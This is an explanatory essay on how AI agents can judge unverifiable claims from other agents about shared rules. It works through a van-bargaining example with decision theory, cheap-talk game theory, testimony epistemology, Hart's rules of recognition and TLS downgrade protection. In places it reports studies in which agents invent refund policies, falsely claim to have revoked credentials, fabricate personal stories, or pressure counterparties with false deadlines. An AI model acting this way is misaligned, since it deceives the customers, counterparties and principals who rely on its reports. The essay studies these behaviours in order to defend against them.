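# How AI agents should treat unverifiable claims by other agents about shared rules

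## What counts as an unverifiable claim about shared rules?

An unverifiable claim is one that the hearer cannot check with the means and time available before it must act. People often encounter such claims, as when a stranger outside a station says that the last train has gone and the only taxi is about to leave. AI systems that bargain, play or work with one another now encounter them too. The awkward cases concern shared rules, meaning the protocol, limits and procedures that all parties should follow. When one party announces that a deadline has moved, the other has to choose between following the old rules and the new ones, and the speaker often stands to gain from the choice.

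In this field, an agent is an AI system that acts over several steps towards a goal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a large language model (the kind of system that produces a chatbot's text) inside software that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose authority it acts. A counterparty is an agent on the other side of the interaction, acting for a different principal.

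Agents with different principals have begun to meet in markets. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic gave 69 of its employees an agent each and let the agents trade the employees' belongings for a week. The agents negotiated in ordinary language, with no preset protocol and no human approving the terms, and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Agents that serve different people in one organisation also meet in shared documents, calendars and codebases. Researchers have agents play bargaining and pricing games too, which let the researchers control what each agent knows. From conversations with firms in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues concluded that organisations rarely connect agents to one another on purpose, though consumers' own agents had started to appear as "users" of company services.

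Their report sorts deployments by how much governance the parties share. Inside one organisation, a single owner sets the rules for every agent. On a shared platform, several organisations accept a common framework, so an agent can at least consult the text or ask the operator. In open settings, the only shared rules may be those the public infrastructure enforces.

### Six rounds or four

Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent are bargaining over a used van on an online platform. The platform's published rules allow six rounds of offers, and if the last round ends without agreement, both sides leave with nothing. After round three, the seller's agent writes that the platform has cut the limit to four, so the next offer is the last. The buyer's agent cannot reach the platform in time to check.

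In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) ran a game much like this one but without the disputed limit. Buyer and seller agents haggled over groceries for up to six rounds, each sending a price and a free-text message every round. If the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint. If that never happened, both scored zero. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 took more than four and a half rounds on average to close, whatever they knew about each other's limits. With a maximum of six rounds, that average means at least a quarter of their deals came after round four, so a cut from six rounds to four would affect agents like these.

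### Rules, states and outcomes

The seller's message is a rule claim, which asserts what the shared rules are or that they have changed. A state claim describes how things stand now, such as "Another buyer has already offered more for the van." An outcome claim reports that something has happened, such as "Your deposit has arrived."

False claims about rules are easy to find in tests of AI agents. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested agents in customer-service jobs where the company would profit by withholding something it owed. In one case, the customer had a right to a refund to her card, and the company's agent made up a policy about opened packages. Across about 4,000 lies, inventing a policy was the most common tactic in five of the eight lines of business, although some of those lies came from runs in which the researchers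 had told the agent to lie. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) presents a benchmark for agents that negotiate refunds, bills and sales on a person's behalf. One of the scripted counterparty's seven tactics is to cite a legal or policy cap that does not exist.

*DecepEval* (2026) includes a cybersecurity case of a false outcome claim, in which an agent reported that it had finished revoking a set of access credentials when it had not. The customer-service researchers guarded against such claims by reading final outcomes from the state of the simulated system and ignoring what the agent announced, because an agent can say that a refund has gone through without sending any money.

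Real messages often mix these kinds of claims. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, distinguishes in its judging instructions between invented facts or authority ("legal requires Y"), false statements about the speaker's own budget or fallback options, and misstated rules. A sentence like "my boss has approved an exception to the cap" fits more than one of these categories because it reports both an event and a rule. The seller's message does too, since it asserts that the platform did something and that the limit is now four. Both agents can see the round count, so if the limit is four, they can work out that the next offer is the last.

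Separating these parts of a message is useful because they call for different evidence. An event usually leaves a trace, such as a ledger entry or a password that no longer works. A rule has a written text and someone with the authority to amend it. A false rule claim can also do wider damage than a false state claim, because it changes which actions the receiving agent thinks are open to it.

### Checking at once, at a cost, or too late

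Whether a claim is verifiable depends as much on what the hearer can check, and how much time it has, as on the claim itself. The buyer's agent can immediately confirm that three rounds have passed because it has the log. It could look up the limit almost as easily with a live connection to the platform, but without one it can't verify a claim about the limit. A speaker therefore has reason to make a false claim late, when the hearer has less time to check it.

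Many claims fall in between, because an agent can check them only by using up a limited resource. The simulated customer in the refund case could look up both her record and the written policy, but she had a limited number of lookups, and the researchers varied how readily she used them. In Liu's benchmark the agent has at most ten turns, and it uses one whenever it asks its principal for approval or escalates a complaint. Some of the scripted counterparties falsely insist that no escalation path exists, which the agent can disprove by using a turn to try escalating.

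How hard a claim is to check also depends on its subject matter. Reid and colleagues point out that a program can verify code quickly, while legal work needs a qualified practitioner's judgement. "The tests pass" is therefore much easier to check than "the contract permits it".

Other claims can't be checked until the hearer has committed itself. A counterparty's true price limit is the standard case, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues define credulity in bargaining as the extent to which an agent accepts unverifiable claims from its opponent. Claims that an offer is about to expire are worse, because the hearer can test them only by letting the deadline pass, and it loses the offer if the claim was true. Liu's counterparties sometimes make such claims when the offer will in fact keep improving. The buyer's agent has the same problem, since it would have to end the fourth round without a deal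 to learn whether there is a fifth.

Evidence may still turn up later, which helps when the parties will meet again but not in a one-off deal such as the sale of a van. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a test in which an agent makes ten to fifteen decisions about a world it cannot see, relying on reports from four scouts, one of which lies at a fixed rate. The reports overlap, so a lie eventually contradicts an honest report. The agent may be unable to check the first report it gets, but by the tenth decision it can know a good deal about the scout that sent it.

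### Claims, instructions, promises and offers

Philosophers of language distinguish the content of an utterance from its force, which is what the speaker is doing with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* entry notes that a speaker can assert that a door is shut, ask whether it is, or order someone to shut it. It also retells Elizabeth Anscombe's story of a man who shops from his wife's list while a detective follows and writes down what he buys. The two lists end up identical, but a mismatch between the detective's list and the cart would be a mistake in the list, while a mismatch between the wife's list and the cart would be a mistake in the shopping.

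"The limit is now four rounds" is true or false, like the detective's list, and evidence bears on it. "Accept now" is an instruction, like the wife's list, so no evidence could make it true. The buyer's agent should instead ask whether the sender has any authority to instruct it, which a counterparty normally doesn't. A promise ("I'll deliver by Friday if you accept") commits the speaker to a future act, so the agent should ask whether the speaker will keep it.

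An offer proposes terms that the other side can accept. Bargaining software tends to handle offers separately from messages. Liu's agents send a message each turn along with one structured action, such as propose, accept or reject, and in the grocery game the trade depended only on the submitted prices. An offer in such a system needs little trust, because the recipient can see it and the system will act on it. But the accompanying message is often cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked.

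These categories overlap in practice. "You're standing on my foot" is grammatically a report, but on a crowded subway it is also a demand. The seller's remark about the limit likewise pushes the buyer to accept now. Developers reasonably worry about prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction to the agent inside ordinary-looking text, and they try to build agents that refuse orders from outsiders. But an agent that refused every such order could still be misled by the seller's claim, and would then faithfully follow its own principal's wishes while holding a false belief about the rules.

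Some statements become true when someone with the right authority makes them. A person with that authority can appoint a treasurer by saying "you are now Treasurer", but a bystander can't name a ship by declaring it named. Similarly, the platform can set a limit of four by announcing it, while the seller's agent, using the same words, can at best report the limit accurately.

### Lies, errors and indifference to truth

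Suppose the report is inaccurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it. A seller's agent that has the six-round rule in its instructions and writes "four" fits this definition fairly well. An agent that misread a notice about another category of goods has made an honest error. An agent that truthfully writes that the platform has shortened some negotiations to four rounds, hoping the buyer will draw the wrong conclusion, is paltering, or misleading with a true statement.

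The definition is hard to apply to machines because it requires the speaker to address a person and expressly rules out lying to robots. It is also disputed whether a language model has beliefs or intentions. Experimenters therefore measure a stand-in for belief. In the customer-service study, the model first answered a neutral question about what the customer was owed, and the researchers scored it for deception only where it had answered correctly. That check covers the entitlement but not invented fees or deadlines, which the researchers had to assess by comparison with runs that contained no incentive to deceive. A made-up deadline, which is what the buyer's agent has to worry about, is therefore harder to identify as a lie than a false denial of a refund.

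A third possibility is that the speaker does not track the truth at all. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this bullshit. As *The Polite Liar* (2025) explains his view, a liar has to keep hold of the truth in order to conceal it, while the bullshitter is indifferent to how things are. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned the idea into a number:

BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability a model assigns to a statement, when asked separately, and whether it asserts that statement. An honest speaker has r near +1 and a consistent liar near −1, so both get an index near 0. The index approaches 1 when a model's assertions have little to do with the probabilities it assigns.

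Liang and colleagues then compared shopping assistants before and after training on human approval. When the assistant had no information about a feature the customer wanted, one small model, Llama-3-8b, claimed that the product had it 20.9% of the time before the training and 84.5% of the time after. They found that the model's statements no longer followed its own estimates of the truth, although it had not become much more confused about what was true. Llama-3-8b is old, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that rewarding agreeable answers can produce this kind of speaker. Newer models also make odd claims. In Anthropic's marketplace, one agent explained a slow reply by saying that it had been busy moving into a new place and had acquired an interesting chair. The agent had no obvious reason to make this up, and the company suspects that the model had slipped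 into playing a human.

An agent that is mistaken, one that is indifferent to the truth, and one that is lying can all make the same claim, and the immediate risk to the buyer's agent is the same. A follow-up question would achieve something different with each. An agent that misread a notice can point to the notice, which may reveal the mistake. An indifferent agent may supply a plausible source as readily as it made the claim. With a lying agent, the most useful evidence is what it stands to gain, as a seller does when the buyer hurries.

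### Two ways for the buyer to go wrong

If the claim is false and the buyer's agent believes it, the agent makes its best offer in round four, with two rounds of bargaining left. The seller's agent accepts, and the buyer pays more for the van than if the agent had waited. Nobody on the buyer's side may ever find out. In Anthropic's experiment, people represented by a weaker model got worse prices and generally didn't notice, and an overpayment caused by a false deadline would be at least as hard to spot.

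If the claim is true and the buyer's agent dismisses it, the agent makes a cautious bid and saves its better bids for later rounds. The platform closes the negotiation before the agent can make them, so a sale that both principals wanted falls through. The buyer loses the whole benefit of the purchase instead of part of it.

The seller also loses the sale in that case, so an honest seller's agent has good reason to send the warning, but a dishonest seller's agent has a reason to send it too and would use the same words.

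## When is it rational to believe a claim that cannot be checked?

Because honest and dishonest sellers would send the same message, the buyer's agent can't use the wording to decide whether to believe the claim. It has to estimate how likely the claim is to be true, and how bad it would be to believe a false claim or reject a true one. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, has a short rule that combines these estimates.

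### Weighing the two mistakes

Let A be the loss from wrongly disbelieving a claim, B the loss from wrongly believing it, and p the probability that the claim is true once the agent has heard it. An agent that believes the claim loses B whenever the claim is false, so its expected loss is (1 − p)B. An agent that disbelieves loses A whenever the claim is true, so its expected loss is pA. Believing is cheaper when (1 − p)B is less than pA, which rearranges to:

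p > B / (A + B)

Suppose missing the van would cost the buyer $40 and making its best offer two rounds early would cost $15. The threshold is then 15/55, or about 0.27. If a similar van were available elsewhere, so that missing this one would cost only $15, the threshold would rise to 0.5.

To "believe" a claim here means to act as though it were true. An agent that thinks there is a 34% chance that the limit has been cut from six rounds to four should bid as though round four were the last, even though it thinks the limit is probably still six. It shouldn't report the new limit as a fact to its principal or to other agents.

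To estimate p, the agent needs to know how often the platform changes the limit, and how often sellers report a change when there has been one and when there hasn't. Suppose the platform shortens 5% of negotiations, sellers always report a real cut, and 30% of sellers claim a cut when there hasn't been one. In 1,000 negotiations there would be 50 true reports and 285 false ones, so p would be 50/335, or about 0.15, and the agent should ignore the message. If only 10% of sellers made the false claim, there would be 95 false reports, so p would be 50/145, or about 0.34, and the agent should act on the message.

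| Sellers who claim a cut when there was none | Chance that the claim is true | Expected loss from acting on it | Expected loss from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.15 | $12.76 | $5.97 |
| 14% | 0.27 | $10.90 | $10.93 |
| 10% | 0.34 | $9.83 | $13.79 |

The answer changes near 14%. That cutoff equals A/B multiplied by the prior odds of a change, here (40/15) × (5/95), so it depends heavily on the prior. If the platform shortened only 1% of negotiations, the cutoff would fall below 3%. An agent that knows its counterparties well can still make the wrong decision if it has only a vague idea of how often the rules change.

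### What a check is worth

A perfect check would remove the loss the agent expects from its best guess. When 30% of sellers make the false claim, the agent ignores the message and expects to lose 0.149 × $40, so a check is worth up to $5.97. When 10% do, it acts on the message and expects to lose 0.655 × $15, so a check is worth up to $9.83.

The check is worth more with the more honest sellers because the agent is then closer to undecided. Its value peaks at $10.91, when p equals the threshold, and falls to zero when the agent is certain either way. An unreliable check is worth less, and one that is right 90% of the time would be worth about $4.10 with the less honest sellers.

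Agents can do worse by checking too much. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) describes tournaments in which one agent described a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car to another. The receiving agent could use tools to check half of the attributes, but each check reduced its score. Grok 4.1 Fast judged the attributes most accurately overall, but it lost so much of its score to checks that Gemini 3 Flash did better as a receiver. The researchers then told Grok how often the tournament's most successful receivers had checked each kind of claim, and suggested a limit on the total deducted for checks. In the larger version of the game, Grok's deductions for checks fell by 18.7% and its score rose by 6.5%, with no loss of accuracy.

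### Cheap talk and the speaker's interests

How often people make false claims depends on what they stand to gain. Farrell and Rabin (1996) illustrate this in *Cheap Talk* with a job applicant, Sally, who knows her ability while the employer doesn't. If able people enjoy the demanding job and less able people would hate it, Sally has no reason to lie, and the employer can ask her. But if the job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the employer learns nothing.

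The van seller is like the second Sally, since it gains from being believed whether or not the platform has cut the limit. If every seller acted on that incentive, all of them would announce a cut, and p would fall back to the 5% prior. The message is informative only because some sellers won't lie, whether from honesty or from fear of the consequences. With the numbers above, the buyer's agent should act on the claim only if at least 86% of sellers whose limit hadn't changed would refrain from claiming a cut.

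More conversation doesn't solve this problem. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves that, in a model of conflict between groups, free messages carry no information when every type of speaker wants the same response, no matter how many rounds of talk the parties have.

Most relationships fall between shared interests and outright conflict. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that an informed speaker in that middle ground reports only a range in which the truth lies.

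Suppose a truck is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 minutes late. The trucking company's agent knows the delay, and a warehouse's agent has to schedule a loading dock. The warehouse wants to plan for the exact delay. The trucking company wants it to plan for 12 minutes more, as a cushion, but a much larger cushion would leave the driver waiting. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the delay the warehouse plans for and the one that side wants it to plan for.

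If the trucking agent gave exact figures, it would add 12 minutes. The warehouse's agent would learn to subtract 12, so the trucking agent would add 24, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. Vague messages avoid this problem. For example, the trucking agent could report a delay of up to 26 minutes as "short" and anything above that as "long", and the warehouse would plan for the middle of each range, 13 or 63 minutes.

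If a truck is 20 minutes late, the trucking agent wants the warehouse to plan for a 32-minute delay. The warehouse will plan for 13 minutes if the agent says "short" and 63 if it says "long". The 13-minute plan is closer to what the agent wants, by 19 minutes to 31, so the agent does best by telling the truth. If the truck is exactly 26 minutes late, the agent wants a plan for 38 minutes, which is 25 minutes from either plan, so the boundary between "short" and "long" is at 26 minutes.

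The ranges get coarser as interests diverge. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for this version of the model: each range is longer than the one below it by four times the speaker's bias. On the truck's scale, a bias of 1 minute allows up to seven ranges, 4 minutes allows four, 8 allows three and 12 allows two. At 25 minutes or more, no message can be informative.

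These are upper limits, because the hearer can always treat the messages as noise, and then the speaker has no reason to make them meaningful. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin think this outcome is absurd when the parties share a language and the speaker has no reason to lie. In their view, people start from the ordinary meaning of a statement and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

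Language models have so far revealed more than the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave the informed speaker's role to eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models typically stated the true number plus their bias, even when the researchers told them to maximise their own payoff. A hearer that knew the bias could subtract it to recover the true number.

When the researchers told the reasoning models how many ranges the theory called for, the models often stated the correct range, so they had some ability to be strategically vague but didn't use it unprompted. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews experiments in which people also reveal more than the theory predicts. The theory helps identify when a speaker has a reason to mislead, but the false-claim rate in the threshold rule has to come from observing what agents do.

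### Would the speaker say it anyway?

Farrell and Rabin describe two properties that make a free statement more credible. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the hearer to believe it when, and only when, it is true. A statement of intent is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has a reason to follow through. When two colleagues want to eat together and one says "I'm off to Eatery 2", the statement has both properties. She gains nothing by sending her colleague to the wrong place, and once she expects him at Eatery 2, she wants to go there herself.

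Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that a statement can be self-committing and still give the hearer no information. In Farrell and Rabin's version of his example, two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits. Each gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If they choose differently, the rabbit hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets 0.

"I'll hunt stag" is self-committing, because if the speaker's partner believes it and hunts stag, the speaker does better by hunting stag too (9 instead of 8). But a hunter who secretly plans to hunt rabbits would also say it, since she gets 8 instead of 7 if her partner hunts stag. Farrell and Rabin accepted this logic but suspected that talk would help anyway.

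Experiments give each view some support. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) had volunteers announce their plans before playing one of two similar games. In the first, a player who intended to play safe had nothing to gain by influencing the other's choice, and players who announced the risky but jointly better choice kept their word 87% of the time. In the second, which had the stag hunt's incentives, they kept it 45% of the time. Even so, announcing plans in the second game raised how often pairs reached the better outcome from 5.5% to 18.5%.

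The order of events also affects credibility. *Pre-Play Communications and Credibility* reports a test with one speaker and one hearer. Players made the risky choice 94% of the time after the speaker had signalled it, compared with 35% when nobody could communicate. The signal lost much of its credibility when the hearer knew that the speaker had already chosen its action. A claim about an existing rule is similar, because the platform has set the limit before the seller speaks.

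"The limit is now four rounds" fails the self-signalling test, because the seller wants the buyer to believe it whether or not it's true. The self-committing test doesn't apply, because the seller can't change the platform's limit through its own actions. The seller could instead state an intention, such as "I'll walk away after round four," but a seller who planned to stay would say the same thing, and if round four ended without a deal, it would usually gain by staying for round five.

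A claim about a shared rule is much more credible when both agents benefit from following the same rule. Suppose two agents are assembling one dataset for different companies, and one says that the dataset now uses a new date format. That agent gains nothing from a mismatch, and once the other agent has switched, it has good reason to use the new format too. An agent can therefore trust claims about formats, channels and meeting places more than claims about deadlines, caps and fees, where one side's loss is often the other's gain.

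The buyer's agent could also be more trusting if the seller said the platform had extended the limit to eight. If that were false, the buyer might hold back its best offers until after the sale had collapsed, and the seller would lose too. But passing these tests only rules out a motive to lie, and a sincere agent may still have misread the notice.

### When silence counts against a speaker

Sometimes the seller could prove its claim. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk, in which a speaker can lie freely, with disclosure games, in which a speaker can withhold information but can't lie. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who began the study of disclosure games in 1981, found that under certain conditions withholding information doesn't help the speaker.

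In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) turned their argument into a simple game. A sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and either reports it truthfully or says nothing. The receiver then guesses the number and earns more for a more accurate guess. The sender earns more when the guess is high.

A sender with a 5 should report it. Silence therefore means 4 or less, so a sender with a 4 should report it too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues down the scale until only a sender with a 1 has no reason to speak, so the receiver should guess 1 whenever it hears nothing.

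Over 45 rounds, real senders withheld more than the theory predicts, and receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. Receivers improved when the researchers told them how often senders had reported each number. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) describes how, across similar experiments, senders also often hide bad news and receivers remain too optimistic about what they haven't heard.

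The buyer's agent can apply this reasoning by asking the seller to forward the platform's notice. In the case where 10% of sellers make the false claim and p is 0.34, suppose a seller with a real notice would forward it 90% of the time and nobody can forge one. If the seller doesn't forward it, p falls to about 0.05, and the agent should ignore the claim.

If 20% of honest sellers could forward the notice, p would fall only to about 0.30, and the agent should still act on the claim. With these numbers, a missing notice should change the agent's decision only if at least 29% of honest sellers would have produced it.

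So the inference from silence depends on whether an honest speaker would have supplied the evidence. There are several reasons why it might not:

- It may not have the evidence. The platform might have shown the new limit on a screen that the seller's agent can't copy.
- Providing the evidence may cost too much in time or money. Mahmud and colleagues note that silence becomes ambiguous when verification is costly or only sometimes available.
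- The speaker may have another reason for secrecy, such as a confidentiality duty to its principal.
- It may not know what would persuade the hearer. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) discusses how uncertainty about the audience's preferences can make silence the safer choice.
- It may expect the hearer to misunderstand the evidence, or to have it already.

Genuine evidence can mislead when the speaker chooses which parts to show. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one model costs less over its lifetime. Every figure may be accurate, but the customer should still ask which comparisons the salesman left out.

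Mahmud and colleagues varied the rules for one pair of models. When claims were free and uncheckable, the sending agent invented and exaggerated more. When the receiver could see the truth about anything the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped inventing things and instead left out unfavourable facts.

### Whether a stranger deserves default belief

The threshold rule requires a false-claim rate, but an agent may know nothing about the speaker. Philosophers have long debated what a hearer should do in that position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main camps. Reductionists, who trace their view to David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a statement reliable, and that those reasons can't ultimately rest on other people's word. Non-reductionists, who trace theirs to Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer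 may believe what people say unless it has a reason to doubt them.

The non-reductionists' best objection to reductionism is that it rules out too much ordinary knowledge. A traveller in a new country asks a stranger where the hotel is and hears that it is three blocks away. The traveller knows almost nothing about the stranger, or about how honest people in the area are, yet seems justified in believing the answer.

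Some reductionists reply that the setting itself provides evidence. For example, a stranger rarely gains anything by misdirecting a tourist. This seems right, but it makes reductionism less demanding than it first sounds.

Reductionists object that believing testimony by default permits gullibility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* describes Jennifer Lackey's example of an alien who drops what looks like a diary written in English. The finder has no specific reason to doubt the diary, but also no reason to think the aliens use these words as English speakers do, or that the diary isn't ironic. Lackey concludes that believing it would be irresponsible.

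Some non-reductionists answer that hearers must stay alert for signs of unreliability. This brings them close to Elizabeth Fricker, a reductionist who says hearers have a duty to monitor speakers. According to the encyclopedia, it is unclear how substantive their remaining disagreement is.

Even a non-reductionist need not believe the seller's claim in the van example by default, because the platform's published limit of six is already evidence against it and the seller has an obvious motive to lie. Reductionists and non-reductionists would disagree more about a stranger with no apparent stake, such as an unfamiliar agent announcing a new file-naming convention in a shared workspace. In applying the threshold rule, the non-reductionist presumes that such agents rarely make false claims, while the reductionist wants evidence of that first.

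The reductionist view, that trust in testimony needs independent evidence of its reliability, seems the better starting point for AI agents. Reid thought default trust reasonable partly because people are naturally disposed to tell the truth. An AI agent's truthfulness depends on its training and instructions, so a designer needs separate grounds for extending default trust to it. Evidence about how reliable similar agents are when they make similar claims would be enough, even without a record of the particular agent.

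### Choices between belief and disbelief

The buyer's agent often has better choices than the two considered so far, which were to bid as though the limit were four or as though it were six.

The agent can ask for evidence, as with the forwarded notice. This works only if the agent responds sensibly to the evidence. In a test reported in *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), agents decided how much sensitive information to disclose. They disclosed more when they were simply told that the setting was confidential. All ten models disclosed less when technical proof of security failed, as they should have, but successful proof had mixed effects and made a few models more guarded. An honest seller gains little by showing the notice to such an agent.

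The buyer's agent can also accept conditionally: "This is my best offer if the platform confirms that round four is the last. Otherwise we continue from my previous offer." This removes any gain from lying about the last round, and an honest seller loses little by agreeing. But the platform has to support conditional offers. If the software closes a sale as soon as the prices meet, as in the grocery game that Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran, a condition in the accompanying message has no effect. Deposits and reputation can strengthen a condition.

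If the platform accepts only plain bids, the agent can look for an act that is tolerable whether the claim is true or false. Suppose it makes a good offer in round four but not its best, and this costs the buyer $6 if there were really two more rounds and $4 on average if there weren't, because the seller would occasionally refuse. The expected loss is then $5.70 when 30% of sellers make the false claim and $5.31 when 10% do. In both cases, this is less than the expected loss from either believing or disbelieving the claim. With these costs, the compromise is the best choice whenever p is between about 0.14 and 0.69. The compromise also makes checking less valuable, because a check can save at most $5.70 in the first case and $5.31 in the second.

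Delay helps when evidence is likely to arrive before the agent has to act. The agent might wait until the last minute of round four in case its connection to the platform returns. But waiting until round five amounts to disbelieving the claim.

Finally, the agent can consult its principal, the buyer. The buyer may have received an email from the platform, and knows better than the agent how much losing this van would matter. If the buyer could settle the question half the time, and the agent had no compromise bid available, asking would be worth about $3 with the less honest sellers and $4.90 with the more honest ones. A busy buyer might reasonably not want to be interrupted for so little, but would probably want to be asked if the purchase were a house.

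## Who can change shared rules, and how would the other parties know?

The threshold rule works the same way for any claim, whether about the limit on rounds or the lowest price the seller will accept. But the hearer has more information for judging a claim about a shared rule.

### Why one party's word is not enough

The seller alone decides the lowest price it will accept, and can change it at any time without telling anyone. If the buyer's agent finds no other evidence for the price the seller states, that means little, because a true statement would usually leave no other evidence either.

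The limit on rounds binds both sides. If the seller could change it alone, it wouldn't restrain the seller. A valid change therefore has to come from an authority both sides have accepted, here the platform, or from the agreement of everyone the rule binds.

The buyer's agent can usually tell by itself whether a four-round limit was set by agreement, because it knows whether it accepted one. If it didn't, only the platform could have set the limit, and the platform has to tell people about a new limit if it wants them to follow it. A real change should therefore leave evidence that the seller doesn't control, such as a notice to both sides or a round counter that now reads "3 of 4".

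Missing traces are evidence against the claim, just as a seller's failure to forward the notice is. Suppose the platform notifies both sides of every cut, and 95% of notices arrive. If the buyer's agent has received nothing, the probability that the claim is true falls from 34% to less than 3%, unless the agent's connection failed before a notice could have arrived.

Some rules change without an announcement. If the agents on a platform gradually stop expecting replies at night, a newcomer may find that the custom has become a rule. Even then, the newcomer can observe the evidence for itself in the behaviour of many parties.

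### Hart's rules about rules

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described how societies deal with this problem. He imagined a community that had only primary rules, which tell people what they must or mustn't do. Its members would have no way to settle doubts about what the rules were, no way to change them deliberately, and nobody to decide whether someone had broken one.

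Hart argued that legal systems fix these defects with secondary rules, which are rules about rules. A rule of recognition identifies what counts as a rule, for example that whatever Parliament enacts is law. Rules of change set out who may make or repeal rules, and how. Rules of adjudication give someone the power to settle disputes.

The van platform's rule of recognition might be that the limit is whatever its rules page shows. Its rule of change might be that the platform can alter the limit by notifying both sides, but never for a negotiation already under way. The buyer's agent could then reject the seller's claim without contacting anyone, because even a genuine notice couldn't shorten a negotiation in its third round. A platform can make some false rule claims easy to detect by limiting its own power to change the rules.

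Hart also saw that the chain of authority has to end somewhere. The rule of recognition exists because officials use it, and no further rule makes it valid. He compared it to the metre bar in Paris, which was the ultimate test of every measurement in metres, so it made no sense to ask for proof that the bar itself was correct.

For an AI agent, the chain ends with something its developer or principal set up before the conversation, such as a web address or an account number for the platform. If a counterparty persuades the agent to replace it, the agent has nothing left to check the counterparty's claims against.

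### Knowing that the others know

An authorised change can still cause trouble if one side isn't sure the other has heard of it. Suppose the two agents assembling a shared dataset want to switch from month-first to day-first dates. If one switches before the other, "03/04/2026" will mean 3 April in some rows and 4 March in others. Neither should switch until it's confident the other will switch at the same point.

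A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. An announcement to a full room comes close to creating common knowledge, because each listener can see the others listening. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses used a puzzle called the coordinated attack problem to show that private messages are much less effective.

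Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose his army. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends "Attack at dawn." He won't attack until he knows that the message arrived, so the second general sends an acknowledgement. The second general doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, so he needs one too. Each delivery adds one more level of knowledge, but whoever sent the last message always needs another acknowledgement.

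Better-designed messages don't help. Suppose a procedure guaranteed that the generals attack together or not at all, and that they don't attack if no messages get through. Of the nights when they attack, take the one with the fewest delivered messages, and consider the last delivery. Its sender can't tell whether it arrived, so he would also have attacked if the enemy had captured that messenger. The procedure never lets one general attack alone, so the other would have attacked too. Both would then have attacked with one fewer delivery, which contradicts the choice of the night with the fewest.

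Halpern and Moses proved that when messages may fail to arrive, no exchange of them can make a new fact common knowledge. The same is true if delivery is guaranteed but the parties can't be sure how long a message will take.

Real systems work because they can accept a small chance of failure. Suppose the enemy captures one messenger in ten. The first general could send three messengers with the same order and attack without waiting for a reply. The second would attack if any of them arrived. If the captures are independent, the first general would attack alone only one time in a thousand.

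Many rule changes don't need simultaneous action. Halpern and Moses describe weaker forms of common knowledge, in which everyone learns a fact within a fixed interval or eventually. A platform that announces a new limit a week before it applies relies on the fixed-interval form.

Designers can also reduce how much the parties need to know about one another. If the dataset agents label every row with its date format, a late switch does no harm. Because the van platform enforces the limit itself, the buyer's agent needs to know only the limit, not what the seller believes about it.

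### How a web connection exposes a false limit

TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, has to deal with false information about shared rules. A browser and a server must agree on a version of the protocol before they have a secure channel, so the browser begins by listing the versions it supports. In a downgrade attack, an attacker on the network removes all but an old, weak version from the list so that the server will use it.

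TLS counters it with a check on the whole opening exchange, or handshake, as specified in RFC 8446, the 2018 standard for TLS 1.3. Each side keeps a record of every handshake message as it sent or received it, and the two sides derive a secret key that an interloper shouldn't be able to learn. Each side then uses the key to compute a short code from its record and sends the code to the other, which checks it against its own record. If someone has edited the list of versions, the browser's record contains the original and the server's contains the altered copy, so the codes don't match and the connection ends before either side has sent anything private.

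This check depends on the interloper not having the key. If the old version is weak enough to break, the interloper may work out the key and forge the code. TLS 1.3 therefore adds a second safeguard. When a server that supports version 1.3 agrees to use an older one, it ends the random number in its reply with a fixed marker, "DOWNGRD" followed by one more byte. If a browser that also supports 1.3 receives this marker, something has gone wrong and the browser must end the connection.

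In most modern configurations of TLS 1.2, the server signs the random number, so an attacker can't remove the marker unnoticed. According to the standard, the protection is weaker with an older key exchange method that lacks this signature.

Browsers once had a related weakness. When a connection failed, many of them assumed that the server was old and tried again with an earlier version of the encryption protocol. An attacker could cause the failures deliberately, and researchers at Google showed in 2014 how to exploit this in an attack they named POODLE. An agent makes the same mistake if it treats a failure to reach the platform as evidence for what its counterparty has told it.

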